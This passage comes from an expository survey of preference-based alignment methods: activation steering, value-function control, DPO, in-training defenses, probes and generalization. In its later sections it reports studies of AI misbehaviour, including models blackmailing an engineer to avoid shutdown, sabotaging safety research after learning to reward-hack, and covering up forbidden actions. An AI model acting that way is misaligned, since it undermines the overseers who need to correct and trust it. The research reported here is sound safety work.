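On commonsense questions, LoReFT trained about 27 times fewer parameters than LoRA. It did worse on arithmetic, probably in part because those answers are long and an edit to the prompt has less influence as the response gets longer. The LoRA scores come from earlier papers, so the two methods were not tuned identically. More importantly for human values, the question-answering tests came from the same datasets as the training examples, so they show how well LoReFT learns a task, not whether it generalizes better than LoRA.

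### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. For each concept, they generated 144 short training examples, half of which contained the concept. The edited model then had to work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it incorporated the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. A separate test measured how well each method detects the concept in existing text.

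| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Wu and colleagues found that steering performed far worse than prompting, even when they selected the best strength for each steering vector and concept. Stronger steering always made answers less relevant to the instruction.

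LoReFT edits activations and leaves the weights fixed, although AxBench counts it as fine-tuning when concluding that fine-tuning beats steering. LoReFT scored higher than LoRA, and on the smaller model it scored about 0.71, against 0.68 for full fine-tuning, which was tested on only 20 concepts. So editing activations is not inherently weaker than changing weights. How developers find the edit matters a great deal. ReFT-r1 and the difference in means both steer by adding a vector, but ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high.

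The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered the model badly, probably because the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the hidden state. Suppose the first entry of the hidden state h is care plus topic, and the second is topic alone. The probe (1, −1) measures care exactly because it subtracts the topic. But adding (1, −1) to h also lowers the topic entry by 1, which changes the subject. If topics are equally common in examples with and without care, the difference in means is (1, 0), and adding it raises only care. Developers therefore can't assume that a reward head trained on preferences would make a good steering vector.

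Later work has narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026) came close to LoRA's score with sparse autoencoders by using supervision to select and label the features. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained edits to imitate how a successful prompt changes the hidden states, with a strength that varies by token. These edits compared favorably with prompting on AxBench, but prompting remained better on IFEval, a test with more complex instructions.

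Prompting has an advantage in these tests because each AxBench concept comes with a short description that someone can turn into a prompt. It wouldn't have this advantage with human feedback, since preference pairs come with no such description. AxBench's concepts are also mostly concrete topics and kinds of text, so the benchmark gives little evidence about values such as care.

### Following the gradient of a value function

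Another way to make the edit depend on the situation is to compute a new one for every token. RE-Control, which Kong and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a small network V to predict the final reward of a response from the hidden state partway through. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, give the procedure:

1. Generate responses with the frozen language model and score each complete response with a reward model.
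2. Train V to predict that score at the last token, and at every earlier token to match its own prediction for the next one.
3. During generation, start with an edit u = 0 and repeatedly update it with u ← u + α∇V(h + u).
4. Add u to the hidden state, pick the next token, and repeat.

V has three layers, so the direction of its gradient can change with the hidden state. If V were linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere, and following it would amount to adding a steering vector. With 4,096 inputs, V also has about 34 million parameters, far more than a steering vector or a LoReFT edit.

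Pref-CTRL keeps this procedure and adds two terms to the training loss for V:

−log σ(V(chosen) − V(rejected)) + (V(generated) − V(chosen))²

Each value comes from the last token of a response. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The second keeps the model's own responses from scoring much higher or lower than the responses people preferred.

Ashrafi and colleagues trained value functions on SHP, which contains ranked Reddit comments, and on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The edited model wins when a language model acting as judge picks its response over the dataset's own preferred response. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, Pref-CTRL's win rates on the training datasets were 0.2 to 1.3 points higher than RE-Control's. DPO, which changed the weights through LoRA, scored 2.2 to 6.6 points higher than Pref-CTRL. With the other two judges, based on Llama and DeepSeek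 models, the gaps were smaller and Pref-CTRL sometimes scored higher than DPO.

They then tested the value functions on two new datasets without retraining. PKU-SafeRLHF covers 19 categories of harm, and Nectar contains GPT-4's rankings of responses from various language models. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Judge | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
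| SHP | PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama | 81.0 | 83.0 |
| SHP | PKU-SafeRLHF | DeepSeek | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | DeepSeek | 65.0 | 67.0 |
| HH-RLHF | Nectar | Llama | 30.7 | 32.3 |
| HH-RLHF | Nectar | DeepSeek | 33.7 | 35.7 |

The advantage is consistent but small. With 1,000 test prompts per dataset, two points is about the size of the sampling error. The low win rates on Nectar don't necessarily mean the edits failed there, because the preferred responses are the best of several models' answers and are harder to beat. More seriously, the transfer tests include neither the unedited model nor DPO. The unedited model might already have won most of the comparisons on PKU-SafeRLHF, so the results can't show how much the edits helped, or whether they transfer better than changes to the weights.

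Gradient ascent on V can also go too far within a single response. The average reward peaked at a step size of 0.5 and 100 steps, and larger values of either lowered it. The reward model that measured this average had also supplied the training scores for V, so the edits eventually reduced the quantity that V was meant to predict, probably because they moved the hidden states away from those V was trained on.

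### Editing activations while the weights learn

Developers can also edit activations only during fine-tuning, to influence what the weights learn, and remove the edit before deployment. One such method, preventative steering, adds a vector for an *undesired* trait. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2025 along with persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build a persona vector. The model answers the same questions under an "evil" and a "helpful" system prompt, a judge keeps the answers that fit their prompts, and the vector is the difference between the two groups' average hidden states.

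Adding an evil vector during fine-tuning can keep the weights from learning the trait. Suppose a hidden state starts with 0 of the trait and the training responses require 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply 1. If the vector already supplies it, the error is zero and the weights don't change. Removing the vector then returns the trait to 0. If the data is harmless and requires 0, the weights must learn −1 to cancel the vector, so the deployed model, without the vector, would end up further from the trait than it began.

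Kaczér and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, using four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. Training on such narrow data can make a model misbehave on unrelated topics. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over the four datasets.

| Method during fine-tuning | General questions | Questions in the trained field |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 |
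| Penalty on movement of hidden states | 18.8 | 36.0 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 22.8 |
| 5% selected harmless examples | 1.0 | 36.3 |

Preventative steering almost eliminated the broad misbehavior, but the model also learned less from the training data. For the model trained on law, the share of harmful answers to legal questions fell from 22.7% to 3.9%. That drop is desirable, but it shows that the vector can also block narrow learning related to the trait. Steering did not reduce performance on harmless supervised tasks, and accuracy on questions in Faroese rose from 41.6% to 48.8%.

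The evil vector severely impaired reinforcement learning. Training a 3B model on math problems normally raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the vector at strength 1, accuracy stayed at 66.0%, and at strength 5, the strength used in the table, it fell to 38.3%. The steered model writes the responses it learns from, so the vector can degrade the training data. But accuracy still reached 91.0% with a system prompt telling the model to be evil, so the trait alone can't explain the damage.

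The penalty on hidden-state movement had no effect here, although it closely resembles ANCHOR, which improved some reward models. The selected harmless examples did best overall, reducing broad misbehavior without weakening narrow learning. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples with answers that were much more predictable to an aligned model than to misaligned models.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes the unwanted concept during training instead of adding it. Casademunt and colleagues introduced it in 2025. They compare hidden states before and after fine-tuning, find the main directions of change, and have a person or a language model pick out the ones that represent the unwanted concept. Fine-tuning then starts again from the original model with the edit

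h′ = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular, have length 1, and span the chosen directions. Nothing an earlier layer writes along those directions gets through, so it can't lower the loss and receives no gradient. The next layer gets no input along them either, so its weights for reading them don't change, for the same reason that features outside the training directions stayed fixed in the two-layer model. The unwanted concept can still enter through directions that Q misses or at layers after the edit.

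*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods in nine experiments with five model families. Each training set showed one trait that the model should generalize and one that it shouldn't. This is a stricter test than checking only for broad misbehavior, where a method that blocked all generalization would score well. In one experiment, the training responses recommended dangerous extreme sports in French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming generally misaligned.

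On average, preventative steering gave one of the better tradeoffs between keeping the desired trait and suppressing the other. CAFT did worse, and a KL penalty did worst. However, Riché and colleagues changed how CAFT finds its directions, so this isn't a test of the original method. They also gave preventative steering an advantage in four experiments by reporting the result for the best of three vectors.

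Their own method replaces the vector with a LoRA adapter trained to produce the unwanted trait. They freeze this adapter, keep it attached while a second adapter learns the task, and then discard it. This method suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly than preventative steering but kept less of the desired one. A variant that learns when to apply the frozen adapter kept about as much of the desired trait as preventative steering and still suppressed the unwanted trait more, although the confidence intervals were wide. In an experiment where a base model learned sycophancy, the adapter suppressed it, while preventative steering and CAFT both failed to.

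## Training the policy directly

Unlike an edit to activations, training the policy changes its weights. Feedback can reach them by three routes:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** uses approved responses. People write a good response or pick one out, and training raises the probability of each of its tokens.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** uses preference pairs. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.
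- **Reinforcement learning** uses responses that the policy has just written, with scores from a reward model.

On the ibuprofen question, supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to copy the careful answer, including its politeness. DPO contrasts that answer with the curt one, so whatever the two share largely cancels out, but training still makes the policy both more careful and more polite. In reinforcement learning, the policy might also produce a blunt warning, which was not part of any human comparison. Whether that response becomes more likely depends on how much weight the reward model gives to care relative to manner.

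### How DPO makes the policy its own reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the policy can also do the reward model's job. They started from the usual reinforcement learning objective, with its KL penalty for moving the policy π away from the reference model π_ref. For a single response y to a prompt x, this amounts to a penalized score:

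r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

If one response had a higher penalized score than another, moving some probability toward it would improve the objective. At the optimum, all responses to a prompt must therefore have the same penalized score, c(x). Rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + c(x).

Computing c(x) would require a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so c(x) cancels. The remaining term is the *implicit reward*: β times the amount by which training has raised or lowered the response's log probability. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

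−log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

Suppose β is 0.1 and training changes the log probabilities of the two ibuprofen answers as follows.

| Response | Log probability, reference | Log probability, trained policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | −60 | −50 | 1.0 |
| Curt | −8 | −12 | −0.4 |

Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is 0.69. After training, the implicit rewards differ by 1.4, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the careful answer is 0.80 and the loss is 0.22. The reward head in the first ibuprofen example gave the same probability with scores of 1.7 and 0.3. Each score is 0.7 above the corresponding implicit reward, so c(x) is 0.7. Reinforcement learning against that head would not tend to move probability between these two answers, because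 their penalized scores are both already 0.7 (1.7 − 1.0 and 0.3 + 0.4).

The smaller β is, the further the policy has to move to produce the same reward difference. With β at 0.01, the log probabilities would have to move apart by 140 instead of 14.

A gradient step on the loss raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes are weighted by βσ(r̂_rejected − r̂_chosen), where r̂ is the implicit reward. In the example, the σ factor falls from 0.5 to 0.2 during training, so a pair that the policy already ranks correctly has less influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model could start to produce poor text.

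"Direct Preference Optimization" (DPO) proves that, under mild assumptions, the implicit reward can represent any ordinary reward function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and matched or beat it on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

### What the DPO loss leaves open

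The equivalence between DPO and reinforcement learning holds for the optimal policy. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) notes that in practice DPO approximates this policy with a trained network, which may be far from optimal on responses outside the dataset.

The loss constrains only the difference between two changes in log probability. Training could lower the careful answer from −60 to −62 and the curt one from −8 to −24. The implicit rewards would then be −0.2 and −1.6, with the same difference of 1.4 and the same loss, even though the answer people preferred would be less likely than before training. The probability that both answers lost must go to other responses, for which the dataset contains no judgments.

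A policy can also rank a pair correctly without being likely to produce the better response. In the table above, the exact wording of the curt answer remains far more probable than that of the careful one. There are many ways to phrase a careful answer, so their total probability could still be higher, but the DPO loss doesn't measure that total. Reinforcement learning does give feedback on what the policy writes, though the feedback comes from a reward model that may be wrong.

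### What changes inside the network

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares how six preference algorithms change the internals of three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model. ORPO adds a preference term to the supervised loss. KTO learns from single responses labeled desirable or undesirable instead of from pairs. All training used versions of UltraFeedback and applied LoRA to the attention weights.

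Sinha and colleagues then fitted linear probes to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones using the difference between their hidden states. The table gives each probe's percent accuracy at its best layer.

| Training | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 84.4 | 89.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 84.7 | 89.0 |
| SimPO | 76.6 | 84.6 | 89.1 |
| DPO | 76.7 | 80.3 | 84.7 |
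| ORPO | 76.9 | 78.6 | 85.4 |
| GRPO | 81.8 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| KTO | 92.2 | 95.8 | 97.0 |

KTO's large lead is hard to interpret because each probe used pairs from the version of the dataset that matched the algorithm, and KTO's pairs may have been easier to tell apart. DPO and SimPO used the same version, so their comparison is cleaner. DPO made preferences about 4 points harder to read in two of the models and had no effect in the third.

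To see how training had changed the model's features, Sinha and colleagues trained crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that learn one set of features for two models. Most features were present before and after training. DPO had changed the directions of many of these shared features, while ORPO had weakened many of them. A probe or reward head fitted before DPO might therefore need refitting afterwards, even if the model still represents the same information.

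These internal changes corresponded poorly to behavior. On MT-Bench, where a language model graded the answers, the Llama model scored 6.33 before training, 6.45 after DPO and 6.31 after KTO. The answers were about equally good even though DPO had made preferences harder to read and KTO had apparently made them much easier to read. Only ORPO clearly made the answers worse, lowering the score to 2.12. Its learning rate was ten times DPO's, so the loss function may not be the cause.

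Training also changed which layer was best for reading preferences. In the Llama model, it was layer 11 before training, 13 after DPO or GRPO, and 24 or 25 after KTO or ORPO. These are the layers where preferences are easiest to read, not necessarily where training changed the weights most. Sinha and colleagues did not modify any components to test which ones caused the new behavior.

### Routing around an unwanted capacity

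Lee, Bai and colleagues ran such a test in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They first located weight vectors in GPT-2 medium, a small language model, that promote toxic words when active. They then used DPO to make the model produce less toxic text. DPO barely changed these vectors, but it made small changes elsewhere that shifted the hidden states away from the region that activates them. When the researchers scaled up the weights that activate a few of these vectors, the toxic text returned.

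A simplified example shows why this matters on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a unit promotes an insult whenever its input is above zero, and its input on a typical provocative prompt is 0.3. Training could subtract 0.4 from the input, which would lower it to −0.1 and keep the unit inactive. But if a more unusual prompt produced an input of 0.9, the subtraction would leave 0.5, and the unit would promote the insult again. Erasing the unit's output would have prevented the insult on both prompts.

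Sinha and colleagues describe a related result from the same work, in which DPO made toxicity harder to read in early layers and shifted it to later ones. GPT-2 medium is tiny by current standards, and toxic wording is easier to locate than dishonesty or carelessness. But the experiment shows that a policy can stop displaying a behavior in training while keeping the mechanism that produces it.

### Preference training under domain shift

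In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested policies on kinds of prompts that their human preference data didn't cover. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B with supervised fine-tuning and five preference algorithms (DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO). In the largest shift, the human preferences were about summaries of informal Reddit posts, and the researchers also tested the policies on news articles.

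Some of the policies learned from *pseudo-labels* instead. A larger teacher model wrote a new response to each prompt, and Karouzos and colleagues marked this response as preferred over the one already in the dataset. The table shows the percentage of the Llama policy's summaries that a language-model judge preferred to a human-written one.

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
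| None | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Supervised, Reddit | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Supervised, then DPO, Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| Supervised, then PPO, Reddit | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| Supervised, then GRPO, Reddit | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| DPO, pseudo-labels for Reddit | 90.5 | 62.9 |
| DPO, pseudo-labels for news | 95.8 | 78.5 |
| Supervised, pseudo-labels for news | 95.7 | 83.4 |

On news articles, DPO, PPO and GRPO scored within two points of one another, and all three did far better than supervised training alone. Karouzos and colleagues emphasize the gap between the two columns, which is 31.8 points for DPO on human preferences and 3.8 for GRPO, and conclude that DPO over-specializes in its training domain. But DPO's gap is large because it improved so much on Reddit posts, and PPO's is negative because it got worse on them. A developer who cares about news articles would have little reason, based on these results, to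 prefer one of the three.

The choice of data mattered much more. Training DPO on pseudo-labels for news raised its score on news by 20 points over training it on human preferences for Reddit. Pseudo-labels for Reddit, from the same teacher, raised the score by only 5, so most of the gain came from training on news. A tenth of the pseudo-labeled news data worked about as well as all of it.

Safety training showed the same pattern when the training examples concerned cybercrime and the test prompts concerned violence. After the Llama policy was trained using GRPO and a reward model based on the cybercrime preferences, an automatic moderation tool classified 39.5% of its responses to the violent prompts as acceptable. With a reward model trained on pseudo-labels for violence, the figure was 95.6%. (A policy that refused everything would also do well on this measure.) The algorithm still mattered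 in some cases. An OLMo policy that had reached 95.6% through supervised training on pseudo-labels fell to 63.1% after DPO on the same data, while KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%.

In a third test, the training questions came from an engineering forum and the test questions from a cooking forum. Scores hardly dropped, but the answers carried over an engineering style as well as helpfulness. When asked why people put vegetables under a roasting turkey, one policy explained at length how they absorb fat and prevent smoke and fires. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalize answers in the wrong field's style, the DPO policy trained on engineering preferences lost 3.8 points, while the one trained on pseudo-labeled cooking questions gained 3.5.

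### Transfer at the cost of diversity

Pseudo-labels made each policy's summaries of the same text much more alike. Karouzos and colleagues had each Llama policy summarize the same text 16 times and measured how much the summaries differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means practically no difference. The score was 0.46 after supervised training on Reddit posts and 0.24 after adding DPO. With pseudo-labels for news, the scores for DPO and the other methods that learn from stored responses fell to 0.07 or 0.08.

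Summaries of different articles were also uniform. About 10% of the summaries from a pseudo-labeled policy followed a template that began with "The article discusses", regardless of subject. The teacher used this template equally often, while human-written summaries used it about 0.2% of the time. Every pseudo-labeled pair compared the teacher's writing with someone else's, so the teacher's style predicted the label perfectly. This is the ibuprofen problem again, with the teacher's style in place of manner. The judge was also a language model and may have favored that style, in which case the high win rates overstate how much the summaries improved.

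Reinforcement learning avoided part of this loss. GRPO with a reward model trained on the news pseudo-labels won 80.2% of comparisons on news, slightly more than DPO, and its diversity was 0.25. One likely reason is that GRPO rewards the policy's own summaries when they score well, whereas DPO repeatedly raises the probability of the teacher's exact words.

### When narrow training changes behavior broadly

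All of these tests required the intended behavior to carry over to new inputs, but unintended behavior can carry over too. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on a selected set. Kaczér and colleagues' models showed the same spread to unrelated questions.

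In a control experiment, users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, and the broad misbehavior did not appear. The assistant produced the same kind of code in both cases, so the code alone can't explain the misbehavior. In the original examples, the assistant acted as a character that doesn't mind harming users would, and training seems to have strengthened that character in general.

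In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used for real models. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users, although neither of these behaviors was rewarded.

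Ordinary safety training on chat conversations then made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on tasks where it used tools. It worked better to tell the model during the coding tasks that cheating was acceptable there. The model still cheated, but the cheating led to much less misbehavior of other kinds. The instruction changed only the meaning of the rewarded action, not the reward or the trained weights.

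### Training on reasons

Anthropic found the same difference between chats and tool use in its own models. In tests with fictional ethical dilemmas, Claude Opus 4 and other models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining about AI characters, including those in science fiction.

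They compared training datasets using three *honeypots*, scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Most experiments used supervised fine-tuning of Claude Sonnet 4.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, assistant behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
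| Similar honeypots, assistant also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Comparing the second and third rows comes closest to isolating the effect of the reasoning, because in both the assistant faces similar temptations and resists them. For the third row, Kutasov and colleagues generated the responses under an extra instruction, such as one to be transparent and respect rules, and then deleted that instruction before training. These responses explained the ethical considerations more fully, and training on them reduced misaligned actions by far more. Choosing responses by their scores from Anthropic's preference model did worse than the 15% in the second row, probably because the preference model was a poor judge of such situations.

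In the advice dataset, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, whereas in the test the AI faces the dilemma itself. Claude wrote each response and then revised it to follow the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Training on the unrevised responses gave a misaligned action rate of 19%, close to the rate with no extra training. So discussing ethics with users did not help much by itself, and most of the effect came from the quality of the answers.

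A separate automated audit covered many other kinds of misbehavior. The model trained on advice did best on this audit, while training on honeypots did not reduce the misbehavior it measured. Similarly, among the released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not. Training on cases like the test thus made the test less informative without reducing misbehavior more broadly.

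Training on documents also generalized. Before chat training, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on synthetic texts about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Together, these texts lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a smaller model, the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. More varied reinforcement learning prompts also helped, even when the variety came from adding descriptions of tools the model had no reason to use.

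People judged few of these responses individually. Their main contribution was the constitution, which Claude applied to thousands of cases, so the results are more about feedback based on a written standard than about ordinary preference labels. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

### Does alignment training generalize?

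Lindsey (2026), at the same company, gives a less favorable assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, posted in December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also cites incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

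The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found datasets that transferred to their honeypots and audits, but the most obvious approach, training on similar cases, transferred badly. They tested a limited set of failures and say they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests don't cover. The later incidents are reason to take that limitation seriously.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence from Anthropic's research program. AI agents devised training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, all ten problems already had public benchmarks, so the agents knew what they were trying to fix, while Lindsey's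 concern extends to behavior that developers discover only after it happens.

The content of the feedback can matter as much as where it is applied. In the summarization tests, switching between DPO, which stored the standard in the policy, and GRPO, which used a separate reward model, changed the score on news by less than a point, while better-matched data changed it by 20 points. Identical feedback can also have different effects, as with Christian and colleagues' reward models. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of intended behavior, then gave them the same alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values depending on which specification the documents described. A fair comparison of placements therefore has to use the same feedback and the same pretrained model.

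## What happens when the same feedback goes to different places

Only a few experiments apply the same feedback at different places in the same pretrained model, and something else usually varies too, such as the learning rate or the scoring method.

### Probes and fine-tuning across many shifts

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest early test in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, using 69 pairs of datasets they built. A reward model learns from the first dataset in a pair to judge which of two responses better follows an instruction, and is then tested on the second. Some pairs only change the subject, for example from Python programming to US history. Others separate properties that went together in training. In one such pair, the better response is always shorter in training and always longer in the test.

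Fine-tuning LLaMA-30B with LoRA worked well when only the subject changed. Training on Python problems gave 84% accuracy on the history questions. But after training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, the reward model scored responses that broke an instruction higher if the prompt offered $100 for breaking it. Across all the shifts, its choices were correct 66% of the time. They matched those of a much cruder rule 70% of the time. That rule picks the response to which the original language model assigns a higher probability.

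Clymer and colleagues then chose 15 varied shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning did badly and tried other methods on them, using the same training data and base model. The best was mass mean shift, which uses the difference in means between good and bad responses as a probe on frozen hidden states and scores a new response by how closely it lines up with that direction. Their main measure is

gain = (accuracy after training − accuracy of the crude rule) / accuracy after training on the test distribution.

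The table gives percentages. Training on the test distributions would give an average gain of about 48% on the 15 shifts. Prompt tuning keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a few vectors that go before the prompt.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Gain, 15 chosen shifts | Gain, large changes of task or format | Gain, shifts that separate properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass mean shift | 86 | 12 | 7 | 14 |
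| LoRA | 94 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Prompt tuning | 84 | −1 | −6 | 9 |

LoRA did better in-distribution and the probe did better on the 15 chosen shifts, much as in Kumar and colleagues' image experiments. However, choosing shifts on which fine-tuning had failed biases the comparison against LoRA. The last two columns must cover a wider set of shifts, because LoRA does better in both of them than on the chosen 15. The probe's lead in those columns is smaller or absent. The probe was also close to chance or below it on 6 of the 15 shifts.

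More recent comparisons have no consistent winner. *Less is Enough* (2026) reports better RewardBench results from LoRA than from training only the head. *GRAM* (2025) reports that freezing some parameters added 2.6 points on RewardBench for an 8B reward model, brought no similar gain for a 3B one, and could lower in-distribution accuracy. In Li and colleagues' image experiments, full fine-tuning matched the linear head on one benchmark only with backbones of 8B or more. On VL-RewardBench it still scored lower at 32B, although they stopped that run at step 150 of 400. Yang and colleagues' frozen reward models, by contrast, usually came last. These differences make sense if the outcome depends mainly on how well the backbone already represents the standard.

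### Reading the truth from a model trained to err

Feedback can also teach a policy to give wrong answers, and a probe might still find the right ones inside it. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on 12 datasets each. The training answers were correct when the prompt mentioned Alice but contained a systematic error when it mentioned Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

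Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The model's output matches the truth on Alice's prompts, so a probe could learn to predict either the truth or the output. On Bob's prompts, probes on middle layers mostly predicted the truth, while some on later layers predicted Bob's wrong answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer whose probe beats chance on in-distribution data by at least 95% as much as the best layer's probe does.

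In the hardest test, the probes were trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The best method reached an AUC of 0.79. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and probes trained on correct answers scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best method recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores, and 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

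This comparison doesn't hold the feedback fixed, because the language model trained on Bob's answers and the probe didn't. But Mallen and colleagues also used the same answers for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The best probing method recovered 76% of the gap after LoRA and 69% after full fine-tuning. The average across all methods was 56% after LoRA and 53% after full fine-tuning, though one method did better after full fine-tuning. Changing fewer weights may make the truth a little easier for probes to recover.

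Later tests are less encouraging about what such probes learn. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Each scored above 0.95 on the kind of falsehood it was trained on, but probes trained on sycophantic lies failed to transfer to other kinds, and probes trained on lies in a setting that inverts expectations scored 0.28, far below chance. A probe trained on every kind together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists, but probes trained on narrow labels don't find it. Transfer between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods was substantially better in base models than in chat models, so training the policy can weaken a probe's ability to generalize.

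Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger and used it to check solutions to math problems. The probe did worse when a character in the prompt agreed with one randomly chosen solution. Most of the methods they tried sorted statements from politicians and commentators by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. They didn't test fine-tuning, so these results are evidence of a weakness in probes but not evidence that fine-tuning works better.

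High transfer scores also need careful interpretation. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), fine-tuning five models on wrong answers raised the AUC of honesty probes by 0.16 to 0.28. In four of the models, probes trained on one question set worked almost perfectly on another. According to the paper, the probes may be detecting traces of the fine-tuning, which would appear in both question sets. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and treats this mainly as a comparison of training data, because all eight are linear and differ most in the data used to train them.

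### Explicit and implicit rewards

Preference pairs can train an explicit reward model, by updating a reward head and its backbone together, or an implicit one, by training a policy with DPO. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds on the same pairs, starting from the same language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B). They measured how often each kind ranked the preferred response higher. The table shows these percentages, averaged over the three models. Each out-of-distribution (OOD) column covers five other preference datasets.

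| Training data | Explicit, in-distribution | Implicit, in-distribution | Explicit, OOD | Implicit, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 77.7 | 79.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 71.6 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 63.1 |
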